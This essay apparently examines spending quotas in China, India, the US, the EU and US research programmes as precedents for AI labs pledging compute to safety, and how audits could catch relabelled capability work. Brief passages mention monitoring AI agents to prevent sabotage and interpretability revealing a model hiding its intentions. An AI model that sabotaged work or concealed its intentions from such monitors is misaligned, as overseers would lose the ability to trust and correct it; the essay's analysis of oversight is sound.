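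But bunching appears in reported spending, and it looks the same whether companies hired scientists or relabeled their accountants' salaries as research. To tell the two apart, Chen and colleagues looked at administrative costs. Chinese accounts included research in these costs, so a company could reclassify an office salary as research without changing the total. If companies above the threshold had only added research, their other administrative costs should have been about the same as those of companies just below it. Instead, those costs dropped suddenly at the threshold.

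The researchers then built a model in which companies choose how much real research to do and how much to fake, and adjusted it until it reproduced the patterns in the tax data. They estimate that relabelling made up 24.2 percent of reported research.

Some of a company's real spending may have happened without the target, however. If the company in the example reports 4 million yuan of research after reaching the threshold, and 24.2 percent of that is relabelled, it is doing about 3.03 million of real research, barely more than the 3 million it did before. Nearly all of the increase would be relabelled, even though about three quarters of the total was real. Chen and colleagues do find that the programme led to some extra research, but even when relabelling makes up a small share of total spending, it can make up a large share of the spending that a target was supposed to add.

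Chen and colleagues also used the model to compare policies, and found that a notch works better than a tax credit when relabelling is common. One likely reason is that a credit rewards every yuan a company relabels, while under a notch a company gains nothing by relabelling more than it needs to cross the threshold. They estimate that doubling real research raises a company's productivity by 9 percent, and that the programme is worth its cost if other companies benefit even modestly from the research.

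An AI safety rule with a large reward at one exact percentage would invite the same response. The Chinese study could detect it because the tax authority held detailed accounts for thousands of companies. Five or so frontier labs are too few to plot a smooth curve of spending and look for a bulge at the required percentage. An auditor would have to look for the other sign, a fall in a neighbouring category, such as product testing, in the same quarter that safety spending rose.

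### India's 2 percent law

Since April 2014, India's Companies Act of 2013 has required large companies to spend at least 2 percent of their average profits on corporate social responsibility, which includes causes such as education, health and the environment. The rule applies to any company that meets any one of three thresholds, two of which are a net worth of 5 billion rupees and an annual profit of 50 million rupees. The profit threshold usually decides whether a company is covered, since a company worth 5 billion rupees needs a return of only 1 percent to reach it.

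For the first several years, a company that spent less than the law required only had to explain why in its annual report. *The Impact of Mandated Corporate Social Responsibility* (Dharmapala and Khanna, 2016) studied this version of the law by comparing companies on either side of the thresholds. A company with a profit of 51 million rupees is probably much like one with 49 million, except that the law covers only the first. If their social spending diverges after 2014, the law is the most likely cause.

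Dharmapala and Khanna also collected detailed spending records for a group of large companies by hand. After the law, companies that had been spending less than 2 percent of their profits increased their spending. Those that had been spending more than 2 percent cut back, so the legal minimum became more like a maximum for them.

This effect can cancel out much of what a minimum adds. Suppose two companies each make a profit of 1,000, and one gives 5 while the other gives 40. If both move to 2 percent, each gives 20, and the total falls from 45 to 40 even though both companies now comply. The Indian results don't show that total giving fell in this way, but a government that looked only at the share of companies giving at least 2 percent wouldn't notice if it did.

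The cuts have several plausible explanations. Giving generously set a company apart less once the law made its competitors give too. The law also gave managers an official figure for how much is enough, which they could cite when a charity asked for more or a shareholder asked for less. Some of the pattern may be ordinary fluctuation, because a company with unusually high spending in one year will often spend less in the next, with or without the law.

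AI labs could respond to a minimum in the same way. A lab that would have put 30 percent of its compute into safety might decide that a 25 percent floor is what society expects of it, and struggle to justify the other 5 points to investors. This is an argument against setting a low floor and leaving it there. A floor of 5 percent, for example, could give a lab that already spends 8 percent a respectable reason to spend less.

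### What the law cost, and what happened to unspent money

Investors thought the Indian law would be expensive for companies. Manchiraju and Rajgopal (2017), in *Does Corporate Social Responsibility (CSR) Create Shareholder Value?*, compared the share prices of companies just above and just below the thresholds as news about the law came out. The law caused an average drop of 4.1 percent in the share prices of companies it forced to spend. Share prices did not fall for companies that spent heavily on advertising, perhaps because they could use good works to promote their brands.

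The fall is larger than the rule alone would suggest, since a company that loses 2 percent of its profits every year should lose about 2 percent of its value. Tax explains some of the difference. The company pays 2 percent of its profit before tax and can't deduct the payment, so at a tax rate of about a third it costs shareholders roughly 3 percent of what they would otherwise receive. Investors may also have expected the government to raise the percentage later. A company whose shares fall by 4 percent has a strong reason to look for qualifying spending that also helps the business.

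The law makes it easy for companies to meet the quota with spending they might have done anyway. According to *Beyond disclosure*, it gives each company's board "broad discretion on how and where to spend". A mining company, for example, can build a school beside its mine, where it already wants good relations with the neighbours. The children there benefit, but the company might have built the school without the law.

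In January 2021 India made the rule much tougher. A company that hasn't spent its full share must now pay the remainder into a government fund within six months of the end of the financial year. If the money is for a project already under way, the company can instead put it into a special bank account and has three years to spend it. A company that does neither faces a fine of twice the amount it failed to transfer, up to 10 million rupees (a little over $100,000).

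That maximum is trivial for a large company, but the transfer rule matters more than the fine. Companies no longer gain anything by underspending, because they lose the money either way. Under a similar rule for AI, a lab that promised 20 percent of its compute to safety but used only 12 percent would have to give the other 8 percent to outside researchers. Its managers could still choose poor projects, but they couldn't keep that compute for a product launch.

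Companies reported about 100 billion rupees of social spending in 2014–15 and about 300 billion in 2022–23. Compliance has become routine for many of them. Profits also grew substantially over those years, so the totals don't show how much of the increase came from the penalties.

### American health insurers

The Affordable Care Act, the American health reform of 2010, requires insurers to spend at least 80 percent of premiums on medical care for policies sold to individuals and small employers, and at least 85 percent for those sold to large employers. An insurer that spends less must return the difference to its customers. Healthcare Economist's *What was the impact of regulating markups for US health insurance?* (2023) gives the example of an insurer that collects $100, pays $75 for care and owes a rebate of $5 under the 80 percent minimum.

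Politicians hoped the rule would lower premiums by squeezing overheads and profits, but an insurer below the 80% minimum can also comply by paying out more. If it collects $100 in premiums and pays out $75, it can either cut premiums to $93.75 or raise its payments to $80.

*Regulating Markups in US Health Insurance* (Cicala, Lieber and Marone, 2019) found that insurers took the second route. It used the introduction of the rule as a natural experiment. Some insurers were already above the minimum and did not need to change, while others were below it by different amounts. If the rule changed insurers' behaviour, those furthest below the minimum should have changed the most.

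Medical claims rose almost one-for-one with an insurer's distance below the minimum. An insurer 5 points short, for instance, raised its claims by nearly 5 percent of premiums. Overall, claims costs rose 7 percent for individual policies and 2 percent for group policies. Cicala and colleagues found no effect on premiums.

In the $75 example, the insurer keeps $20 whether it pays the $5 rebate or spends that $5 on more care. The extra care costs it nothing, so it has an incentive to use the $5 to offer a more attractive policy or to avoid haggling with hospitals.

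The rule also limits an insurer's profit margin but not its total profit, as Cicala and colleagues point out. An insurer that pays $80 for care may keep $20 for overheads and profit. If its medical costs rise to $88 and it can raise its premium to $110, it may keep $22. An insurer at the limit can therefore earn more only if care becomes more expensive.

Customers didn't necessarily lose out, since the higher claims may have paid for more treatment. But hospitals may simply have charged more for the same treatment, in which case the money moved from insurers to hospitals. Cicala and colleagues don't say whether the country was better or worse off. Insurers did pay the money out, so an auditor who checked only the 80 percent target would have reported a success.

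A rising share is also weak evidence of the rule's effect. Zhao, in a separate paper on the rule, notes that insurers in the individual market spent an average of 84.1 percent of premiums on care in 2011 and 92.9 percent in 2016. The minimum was only 80 percent, so it can't explain most of that increase. From 2014, the same reform made insurers accept customers who were already ill, which probably had a much larger effect on their claims.

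An AI lab's safety team would be in the same position as the insurers if its quota gave it more compute than its good projects needed. The surplus would cost the team nothing, so the team would have little reason to use it carefully.

### Funds with green names

Investment funds face a different kind of quota, which applies only if they choose to use certain words in their names. Under guidelines from the European Securities and Markets Authority, a fund with a word such as "sustainable" or "ESG" (environmental, social and governance) in its name should use at least 80 percent of its investments to meet the environmental or social aims it advertises. The guidelines applied to new funds from November 2024 and to existing ones from May 2025.

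The 80 percent test is fairly weak because each fund describes its own aims. A second test, which is harder to get around, requires funds with "sustainable" or an environmental term in their names to also exclude companies that earn more than a set share of their revenue from fossil fuels. The limits include 1 percent for coal and 10 percent for oil.

Suppose a "sustainable" fund has 5 percent of its money in an oil company. It can sell the shares, or it can keep them and change its name. Selling might reduce its returns if oil does well, while a new name requires little more than paperwork and a letter to investors. Around the 2025 deadline, hundreds of European funds changed their names. Many dropped the sustainability term, and others switched to words with looser conditions, such as "transition". Some funds adjusted their holdings or tightened their investment policies, but many found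 it easier to comply by renaming.

This was not necessarily a failure. The guidelines exist to stop funds from misleading investors, and a fund that holds oil shares does not mislead them if its name makes no environmental claim. But the guidelines would be a poor way to move money out of oil, because a fund can avoid them by changing its name and keeping its shares.

Since 2001, the United States has applied an 80 percent rule to fund names that refer to a type of investment, an industry or a country. In 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission extended the rule to names that suggest a focus on qualities such as sustainability. It later postponed the compliance date, so there has been little time to see whether American funds will change their holdings or their names.

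### Which case is most like a lab's pledge

The table compares the five cases. "Relabelling" includes changes of name or definition that let a company comply without changing what it does.

| Rule | Enforcement | Real change | Relabelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada: drug makers spend 10% of sales on research | None, but a regulator publishes the ratio | Above 10% from 1993 to 2000, down to 4.1% in 2024 | Little under the regulator's fixed definition, but the industry wants a broader one |
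| China: companies spend 3% to 6% of sales on research to get a tax cut | Companies below the threshold pay the higher rate | Some extra research | 24.2% of reported research |
| India: large companies spend 2% of profits on social causes | An explanation at first; forfeited money and fines since 2021 | Low spenders gave more, and some high spenders gave less | Hard to measure, because companies choose the projects |
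| United States: insurers spend 80% or 85% of premiums on care | Rebates to customers | Claims rose by 7% for individual policies and 2% for group policies; premiums did not fall | Not needed, since higher claims count |
| EU: funds with sustainable names put 80% into matching investments | National regulators | Some funds changed their holdings | Many funds changed their names instead |

Canada's pledge is the most similar to an AI lab's. Companies made it voluntarily while they wanted something from the government, it was not legally binding, and they promised a percentage of a total that kept growing. The pledge also led to an argument over what counts as research, which resembles OpenAI's shift from "superintelligence alignment" to "AI safety" in general. Governments or regulators imposed the other four rules, whereas a lab that announces its own percentage faces no tax bill, rebate or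 forfeiture if it falls short.

Canada is a partly hopeful precedent because the companies beat their first deadline and stayed above 10 percent for eight years. A safety pledge that lasted that long might cover the most dangerous period of AI development. An outside regulator counted the companies' spending from the start, under a definition they couldn't change, and no AI lab has accepted such an arrangement so far.

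But the Canadian companies had much longer to adjust to the growing cost of their promise. Annual sales of patented medicines grew by a factor of about 4.5 between 1990 and 2001, the year research fell below 10 percent of sales. A lab that triples its compute every year reaches the same growth in compute in about 16 months.

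## Telling safety work from capability work

Even with complete records, an inspector can't always tell whether an AI lab spent money on safety or on capability, because one experiment can make a model both safer and more capable. By contrast, an inspector with full payroll records could have found out which Chinese companies were passing off office costs as research.

### Work that does both

Training a model to follow instructions is the most familiar example of work that serves both safety and capability. A model that does what people ask is less likely to cause harm by accident, but it is also what customers pay for. If a lab counted all of this training as safety research, it would include much of the work that turns a raw model into a chatbot.

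Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it produces an answer, can help improve capabilities even though it looks more like pure safety research. It might reveal that a model is hiding its intentions, but it might also reveal why a model makes mistakes in long calculations, which is a clue about how to fix them. Researchers often can't know in advance which kind of discovery an experiment will produce.

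Monitoring AI agents helps prevent sabotage. It doesn't make the agents cleverer, but it does make them more useful, because a lab that trusts its monitors can let agents run more experiments with less supervision. OpenAI's monitoring system, which needs about a fifth as much compute as the inference it monitors, might also speed up OpenAI's research.

Good security stops thieves from stealing a model and removing its safeguards, and it adds little to capabilities. But a lab would pay for much of it anyway to protect its trade secrets, so a spending target that counted security might produce hardly any extra safety.

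Evaluations are especially hard to classify because a lab can repurpose them. It might write hacking tasks to learn whether a model is dangerous, then use the scores to choose between two training methods or train the next model on the tasks. Dean and Larsen's proposal includes a made-up log of a lab's computing jobs, in which one research job lists an evaluation script next to a set of reinforcement learning environments. The file names alone don't show whether that job measured a model or helped to train one.

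Mixed work also affects how early a lab should commit to a target. In Gan's model, fixing a constant safety share before anyone knows how well safety research will work does little harm, unless that research also advances capabilities. A lab that spends its safety share on mixed work could be committing itself to reaching dangerous capabilities sooner.

### Safety scores that rise with capability

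In their 2024 paper *Safetywashing*, Richard Ren and colleagues used benchmark results to try to separate safety from capability. For dozens of language models, they combined each model's scores on ordinary tests of ability into one capability score. They then checked how closely the models' results on safety benchmarks followed that score.

Scores on many of the safety benchmarks closely tracked models' general ability. More capable models did better, for example, on tests of moral knowledge and of whether a model repeats common misconceptions. A lab could therefore train a larger model, do nothing else, and present the higher scores as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues called safetywashing. On other benchmarks, such as one that penalises knowledge useful for building weapons, more capable models did worse. Ren and colleagues wanted safety researchers to concentrate on goals that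 can be measured separately from general ability.

This method can catch empty claims of progress, but it doesn't give an auditor a definition of safety research. A pattern across dozens of models is weak evidence about any one project. Some abilities that improve with capability also matter for safety. For example, a model that understands its instructions better will cause fewer accidents.

The method has also become harder to use. The correlations describe models from 2024 and earlier, and measuring a correlation requires tests on which models get different scores. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR noted in November 2026 that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, meaning that models already score near the maximum. The newer proposals for compute rules sort research by looking at the work instead of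 benchmark scores.

### A definition built for a cap

Westover and Sheffield published a definition of capability work in November 2026, for use in laws or voluntary pledges that limit it. They wanted cuts to the compute counted under the definition to slow AI progress substantially, even if labs adjusted or renamed projects to avoid having them counted. They also wanted reasonable experts to agree on how to classify a given project, even when they disagreed about how much it would improve a model.

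Counting everything a lab does as capability work would meet all of these requirements. Westover and Sheffield rejected this because it would leave labs no room for safety research under a strict limit. It would also discourage labs from serving outside users, which Westover and Sheffield value because it spreads power and knowledge of what the models can do.

Their definition therefore exempts many types of work, including what they call "narrow safety activities" and "narrow product development". They would drop either or both of these exemptions if auditors found them too hard to apply. Without the safety exemption, every chip-hour of safety research would use up part of a lab's allowance for capability research.

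Westover and Sheffield would rather count harmless work as capability research than miss real capability research. Suppose a lab has 100 units of compute and can spend at most 15 on capability research. If an auditor wrongly counts 3 units of harmless research toward the cap, the lab loses 3 units of research it should have been free to do. If the auditor wrongly exempts 3 units of capability research, the lab can do 18 units of it, a fifth more than the cap allows. The second mistake is likely to grow, because a lab under pressure will look for whatever the auditor exempts and move more work there.

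They treat jobs that use very little compute as negligible, however the definition classifies them. This is sensible under a cap because a lab might need only a few chips to test an idea, but will eventually have to run a large job if it wants to build the idea into a frontier model. The exemption also saves auditors from ruling on thousands of tiny jobs. It would need a rule for adding up related jobs, though, since 1,000 jobs that each use 0.01 percent of a lab's compute together use 10 percent.

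Under a safety floor, ignoring small jobs would strengthen a lab's incentive to favour experiments that use many chips.

### Why a floor needs the opposite caution

It is safest to overcount capability research when applying a cap and to undercount safety research when applying a floor. For example, a lab might use 45 units of compute for customers, 35 for work that is clearly capability research, 8 for work that is clearly safety research and 12 for work that is both. The table shows how counting the mixed work differently changes whether the lab complies with a cap of 40 units on capability research or a floor of 20 units for safety research.

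| Treatment of the 12 mixed units | Capability total (cap of 40) | Safety total (floor of 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Count as capability research | 47, over the cap | 8, below the floor |
| Count as safety research | 35, within the cap | 20, meets the floor |

The lab would like the auditor to count mixed work as safety research under both the cap on capability spending and the floor on safety spending. A cautious regulator would count it as capability research under both, which means defining capability work broadly for the cap and safety work narrowly for the floor.

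A regulator can't measure safety research by subtracting capability research from all research, because some research is neither. Tuning a small model to sort bank statements, for example, might count as narrow product development and fall outside the cap on capability research, but it does nothing to prevent a catastrophe. Dean and Larsen's example disclosure groups together all research with minimal effects on capabilities, whatever its purpose. That is enough to enforce their cap, but a floor on safety research would need a separate definition of safety research and a separate check that the work fits it.

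Strict definitions can also discourage mixed projects. If these projects count toward a cap, they compete with training runs for the same limited chips, and a lab will probably cut the ones that add least to its models' abilities. If they don't count toward a floor, the lab has no regulatory reason to keep them. Such rules could badly hurt research on overseeing powerful models, because better oversight often produces better training data too.

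Labs could reduce this problem by reporting mixed work on its own line, as aid donors do with refugee costs. The lab in the table would report 8 percent for safety and 12 percent for mixed work, and readers who thought the mixed work valuable could add the two. Anthropic excluded mixed work from its 6 percent figure, so a second figure for mixed work would show how much the exclusion lowered the first.

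### From chip logs to a public figure

Verified compute allocation disclosure starts with a log of every job that runs on a lab's chips. Dean and Larsen want the entry for a research job to record its owner, the type of chip, the time, and the code and data it used. The entry would also link to any jobs or AI agents that the job started, and to any agent that started the job. An agent can start many jobs overnight, and these links would let an auditor trace them all back to one project.

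For customers' use, the log would record the account, the model, the amount of text and whether the lab later trains on that text. A monitor's entry would link to the work it monitors. The log would also keep transcripts of what people and models wrote, except where the lab has promised not to store them. An auditor could see how much text those sessions contained but not what it was about.

The lab then converts its chip-hours to a common unit, estimates how much compute sat idle, and classifies the rest with a mixture of AI and human judgement. AI makes it practical to classify millions of log entries. But if the lab's own model classifies them, an auditor should repeat part of the work by hand or with a different model, since even a small bias would affect every total.

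In the third step the lab publishes the totals. Dean and Larsen also want it to publish its conversion ratios, its methods, an estimated error rate, and any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve. The lab would also describe about 30 of its non-capability projects, and projects that use more compute would be more likely to be included.

For a safety floor, the 30 descriptions should be drawn only from projects that the lab counts as safety research. If disguised capability research makes up 10 percent of the compute in that category, the chance of drawing at least one such project is 1 − 0.9^30, or about 96 percent. At 2 percent, the chance is about 45 percent for one report, but a lab that publishes every two weeks and keeps disguising that share would almost certainly have to describe one of these projects within a year. Someone would still have to recognise it from a description written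 by the lab.

The last step is the audit, which has to cover both the reported split and any compute the lab hasn't disclosed. Lifland considers public disclosure desirable but less necessary, since a regulator could enforce a rule using confidential records.

Dean and Larsen worry most about two evasions, misclassifying research and using other companies' compute, each of which threatens one part of the audit. Lifland adds that a lab's models could do AI research while officially serving outside customers, and that the results could then reach the lab. Employees might also hide work from their executives.

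One remedy is to have every report state that the company isn't using outside compute or misclassifying research in these ways. This wouldn't stop a determined cheat, but executives would find it harder to say later that they had misunderstood the rules.

### What a 6 percent error could hide

Dean and Larsen's figure of about 6 percent for the remaining error is an estimate of how well a future system might work. No lab has yet been through such an audit. In the blog edition, they say they published quickly and are "not very confident in any given detail".

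The effect on a safety floor depends on what the 6 percent refers to. For a lab that declares 100 units of compute and reports exactly the required share, the table shows the lowest true share consistent with each kind of error.

| What the error consists of | Lab reports 5% | Lab reports 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 6 units of other work counted as safety research | 0% | 19% |
| 6 undeclared units, none used for safety | 4.7% | 23.6% |
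| Safety figure overstated by 6 units in every 100 reported | 4.7% | 23.5% |

Misclassified work does by far the most damage. At a floor of 5 percent, a lab could pass the audit without doing any safety research. At 25 percent, it would have to do at least 19 units of it, about three quarters of what it promised. To be certain of 5 real units, an auditor would have to require a reported total of 11, more than twice the floor. To be certain of 25, the auditor would have to require 31, about a quarter more than the floor.

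Publishing more reports wouldn't solve this. Honest mistakes in both directions tend to cancel out over a year, but a lab that wants to look safer will err in the same direction every time.

Dean and Larsen made their estimate for a cap on capability research, where an error of this size is easier to tolerate. If a lab with a cap of 15 units secretly used 21, its research would go about 18 percent faster than it would at the cap, assuming, as Gan does, that pace rises with the square root of compute. That is a serious violation, but the cap would still have removed most of the capability research at a lab that used to spend 50 or 60 units on it.

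### Publishing the research

The AI Futures Project proposes a minimum for safety compute that doesn't require auditors to decide whether a project is really safety research. Auditors would check that the lab had published the code and results of everything it ran on that compute. A lab that used the compute for capability research would bear the full cost while its competitors shared the benefit.

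A project that improves a lab's models might be worth $150 million to the lab if nobody else learns how it works, but only $30 million once rivals can copy it. If the project uses $100 million of compute, the lab would gain $50 million by running it in secret and lose $70 million by running it in public.

That reasoning is incomplete, because a lab subject to a floor has to use the $100 million of compute either way. It will compare the $30 million with what it would earn from a safety project, which could be nothing. If it considered only money, it would still choose the capability project. Competition might stop it, since an advance that every lab receives at once doesn't help any of them get ahead. The rule should therefore work best on labs that care most about getting ahead of the others, and less well on labs that mainly want a better product.

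The AI Futures Project doesn't expect publication to remove the problem entirely. It models a policy that gives 25 percent of compute to published safety research and 5 percent to capability research. It assumes that the safety research would advance capabilities as much as another 5 percent of compute spent on capability research would, which doubles the effective amount of capability research in the model. Competitors abroad could also read whatever the labs published.

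Publication also makes some safety research less relevant. A lab won't want to reveal the code and algorithms behind its best model, so its researchers who publish may have to study older or simpler systems. A method for detecting deception in those systems might not work on the model the lab is worried about.

Daniel Tan, who writes about AI alignment, suggested in May 2026 that labs probably have an "internal warehouse" of alignment science that they can't publish because it is too close to their secrets about training models. If this guess is right, a rule that counts only published research would give labs no credit for some of their most practical safety work.

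The AI Futures Project proposes that labs publish their results by default, along with their code, except for categories approved in advance, such as code that reveals a model's architecture. Researchers could ask an auditor to let them withhold more in a particular case. The auditor would have full access to the original records and would be instructed to make sure that any progress on capabilities became public.

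These exceptions bring back part of the classification problem, because an auditor has to decide whether the lab is keeping a detail secret to protect its architecture or to hide an advance. But the auditor has far fewer such decisions to make than if they had to classify every project. The exceptions would also have to cover research that is dangerous to publish, such as a working method for getting a model to help with an attack.

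The group thinks a second version of the floor is about as good as this one. Labs would keep their safety research private. Auditors would verify that it was safety research and estimate how much each lab could gain by using any capability insights from it in its frontier models. Regulators would adjust the floor based on those estimates. This would keep the research relevant, but the public would have to trust the auditors' estimates.

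### What METR could see at Anthropic

METR's 2026 assessment of Anthropic gives some idea of how such an audit might go. METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at the company from August 12 to October 29. Bot Mutiny reports that they held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the access exceeded METR's expectations, although Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR didn't ask to test the unreleased models itself.

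The access let METR compare what Anthropic told the public with what it wrote privately. In August, Anthropic's public risk report said that AI had sped up its research by less than a factor of 2. A confidential edition, which METR read, gave a central estimate just below 2 and said the true figure might plausibly exceed it. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. According to Brinsa, METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". A lab reporting on a 20 percent safety target could make a similar choice of words, and only someone with the underlying figures would notice.

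METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't already public and removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The redactions covered estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks, and forecasts. METR could disclose the redactions and describe which findings depended on the missing material.

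Anthropic said the redactions were meant to keep other developers from speeding up. Sam McCandlish, the company's responsible scaling officer, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Anthropic's reason is fair, and people who want AI to slow down should have some sympathy for it. But a lab could give the same reason in many disputes over its safety share. The best evidence that a supposed safety project is really capability research is how much it improved the lab's models, and the lab would want to keep that secret.

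As part of its assessment, METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its compute between capabilities and safety, but Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped the check midway. Anthropic's 6 percent therefore still depends on the company's own labels. The reason may have been practical, such as a lack of time. Secrecy is a less convincing explanation, because a percentage reveals much less about a lab's methods than the material METR did see. Anthropic says the outside evaluators it plans to bring in will monitor metrics of this kind.

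Access didn't give METR precise answers, either. Its central estimate was that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, but it wouldn't have been surprised by a multiple near 1.3 or 3. If METR couldn't estimate a company's overall progress more precisely after eleven weeks inside it, no auditor will be able to measure whether one interpretability project had "any positive capabilities effects", the standard Dean and Larsen propose. Auditors will have to judge from what the researchers did and how closely it resembles work that has improved models before.

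Redactions on this scale aren't inevitable. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Apart from exceptions that the report identifies, the companies withheld nothing important to its conclusions. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's (2026) *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, but made no redactions. That review was less extensive and based only on the company's internal report, so it contained less for Anthropic to protect.

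Reviewers have also disagreed with Anthropic in public. In May, METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because it relied on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

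METR took no payment from Anthropic for the autumn assessment apart from free use of Anthropic's models, but it acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. An auditor of a safety share would be in a stronger position if the lab agreed beforehand that it could not cancel the check midway and that the auditor could publish the share, the amount of compute in dispute and its reasons for rejecting any labels.

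## Fixed shares inside research programmes

An audit can show that a lab spent its promised share on safety without showing whether the spending did any good. Two fixed shares of American public research budgets offer evidence on whether such spending works, because agencies have paid them more or less in full for decades. One funds research on how genetics affects society, and it created an academic field with little power over genetics. The other gives small companies 3.2 percent of the money that large agencies spend on outside research. At the Energy Department, the initial grants helped young companies considerably, but most of the money went to larger follow-up grants that achieved much less.

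### Watson's 5 percent

The Human Genome Project, which mapped human DNA between 1990 and 2003, is the closest precedent for spending part of a technology's budget on its risks. James Watson, who co-discovered DNA's structure, led the project at the National Institutes of Health (NIH). He surprised most people at a press conference in October 1988 by announcing that part of the budget would pay for research on the project's effects on society. This field became known as ELSI, for ethical, legal and social implications. One fear was that insurers and employers would reject people whose genes put them at risk of disease.

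*Three decades of ethical, legal, and social implications research* (Dolan, Lee and Cho, 2022) traces the funding of ELSI grants, which began at 3 percent of the NIH genome centre's budget and reached 5 percent in 1991. The Department of Energy, NIH's partner in the project, had no such share until Senator Al Gore challenged one of its officials at a hearing in 1989. It then paid 3 percent. In 1993 Congress required the NIH centre to spend "not less than 5 percent".

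By the end of the 1999 financial year, NIH had spent more than $58 million on ELSI and the Energy Department had spent $18.2 million. NIH's yearly spending rose from $1.57 million in 1990 to $23.5 million in 2023, according to ELSIhub's *Connecting with the Ethical, Legal & Social Implications (ELSI) Research Program* (2024). The centre, now an institute, applies the 5 percent to its budget for outside research. From 2018 to 2021 it spent between 5.1 and 5.4 percent, so the legal minimum has also worked much like a maximum. The sociologist Troy Duster, who briefly led the programme's working group in 1996, called the split of 95 percent for mapping and 5 percent for social consequences "particularly absurd" and asked, "What about 50:50?"

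By September 1991 the NIH centre had funded 25 grants and ten conferences, and ELSI researchers have since produced thousands of articles and books. Dolan and colleagues say there was almost no earlier literature on how to think about the social effects of a new technology. The set-aside made NIH the world's largest public funder of bioethics research, according to *Adapt or perish?*, a history of similar programmes in Europe.

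### Research that nobody had to act on

*We have never been ELSI researchers* records that the programme's original goals included developing "policy options", so it is fair to judge the programme partly by its effect on policy. At first it had a working group of lawyers, ethicists, geneticists and doctors that could pursue that goal. The group set up task forces on privacy and insurance and tried to steer the research.

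In 1996 Francis Collins, Watson's successor, vetoed a planned anthology on behavioural genetics. Lori Andrews, the law professor who chaired the working group, resigned and accused the NIH centre of interfering with the group's budget and public positions. Collins denied stopping the group from expressing opinions, but said its autonomy had to have limits because it was "not a free-standing commission". An outside review then found the group's mandate too broad for any single body and recommended moving policy work to the health department, after which the remaining members resigned.

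The advisory groups that followed mostly reviewed grants and suggested research priorities. One of them wrote in 2003 that the institute had "no mandate to oversee the development of policies". Dolan and colleagues leave open whether Collins meant to curb the working group. Other federal committees took over some of the working group's policy role, though few were truly independent of NIH.

*Rethinking Geoengineering Governance Utilizing the Playing God Argument* summarises the philosopher Philip Kitcher's argument that ELSI concentrated on the consequences of genetic research and did too little to steer the research itself. Kitcher also thought that a programme inside the Human Genome Project could not criticise the project independently. The paper nevertheless proposes a 5 percent share for geoengineering research, provided that the researchers are independent.

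Watson may never have wanted ELSI to steer anything. *Grand Challenges in Global Health* quotes him as saying, "It kept us from being attacked." Andrews reported hearing him say that he had wanted a group that would "talk and talk and never get anything done". Andrews had fallen out with the centre and Watson may have been joking, but the first quotation also suggests that he valued the programme as protection.

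### The defence

Supporters can point to the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008, which bars American health insurers and employers from discriminating against people because of their genes. Dolan and colleagues count it among the policy results of ELSI research. They also link the research to a 1996 law that stopped insurers from treating a genetic predisposition as a pre-existing condition. In 1992 the task force on insurance had sent its recommendations to the White House group working on health reform, though the reform bill failed. ELSI findings also contributed to the evidence in the case against Myriad Genetics, in which the Supreme Court rejected patents on natural human genes.

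It is hard to know how much of this would have happened without the ELSI programme, because patients and doctors also wanted protection from genetic discrimination, and Dolan works at a centre that the programme funds. Even if the programme deserves credit for the main law, that law came 18 years after the first grants.

The effects on research practice are easier to credit to the programme. ELSI work improved the consent forms for genetic studies and shaped NIH's rules for sharing genetic data. NIH could make those changes without waiting for Congress.

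Dolan and colleagues think it would be a mistake to demand that an ELSI programme show a direct effect on policy, because academics are often poorly placed to write policy and some useful research has no immediate application. They would rather funders said clearly who is responsible for turning the findings into policy.

### Just above and just below the line

The second share funds the Small Business Innovation Research programme (SBIR), which Congress created in 1982. It has nothing to do with risk, but researchers have much better evidence of what it bought. Federal agencies that spend at least $100 million a year on outside research must give at least 3.2 percent of that money to companies with fewer than 500 employees. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Small Business Research Programs Reauthorized After Six-Month Lapse* (2026), eleven agencies take part, and they awarded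 $4.4 billion in the 2022 financial year.

A company first applies for a Phase 1 grant, which pays for early tests of an idea and was worth up to $150,000 in 2013. Winners can then apply for a Phase 2 grant, worth up to $1 million that year, to develop the idea further.

Comparing all winners with all losers would exaggerate the grants' effect, because officials try to choose companies that are likely to succeed anyway. Howell (2017), in *Financing Innovation*, avoided this problem by using confidential rankings from two Energy Department offices. Officials ranked the applicants in each competition without knowing how many would win, and a separate office then decided the number of grants. If the top two won, Howell could compare the second company with the third, much as the study of India's law compared companies on either side of a profit threshold. Economists call this method a regression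 discontinuity design.

*The Effect of DOE SBIR Grants on Firm Outcomes* (Brown and Howell, 2018) describes the sample as 5,021 applications to 428 competitions between 1995 and 2013. The average competition had about eleven applicants and fewer than two winners. The table shows the published results as reported in the National Academies' *The Impact of the DOE SBIR/STTR Programs*, except for the finding on Phase 2 and venture capital, which comes from Brown and Howell.

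| Outcome | Phase 1 grant | Phase 2 grant |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of raising venture capital | Up 9 percentage points | No effect |
| Patents, weighted by how often others cite them | Up at least 30% | Up, but by less |
| Chance of having any revenue | Doubled | No effect on revenue |

The gain in venture capital is large, since only about 10 percent of companies would otherwise have raised any, according to Howell's *Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation* (2014), an early draft. The size of the patent effect is less certain, though Howell's *Analysis of the U.S. Department of Energy's Energy Efficiency & Renewable Energy* (2019) put it at about 250 percent.

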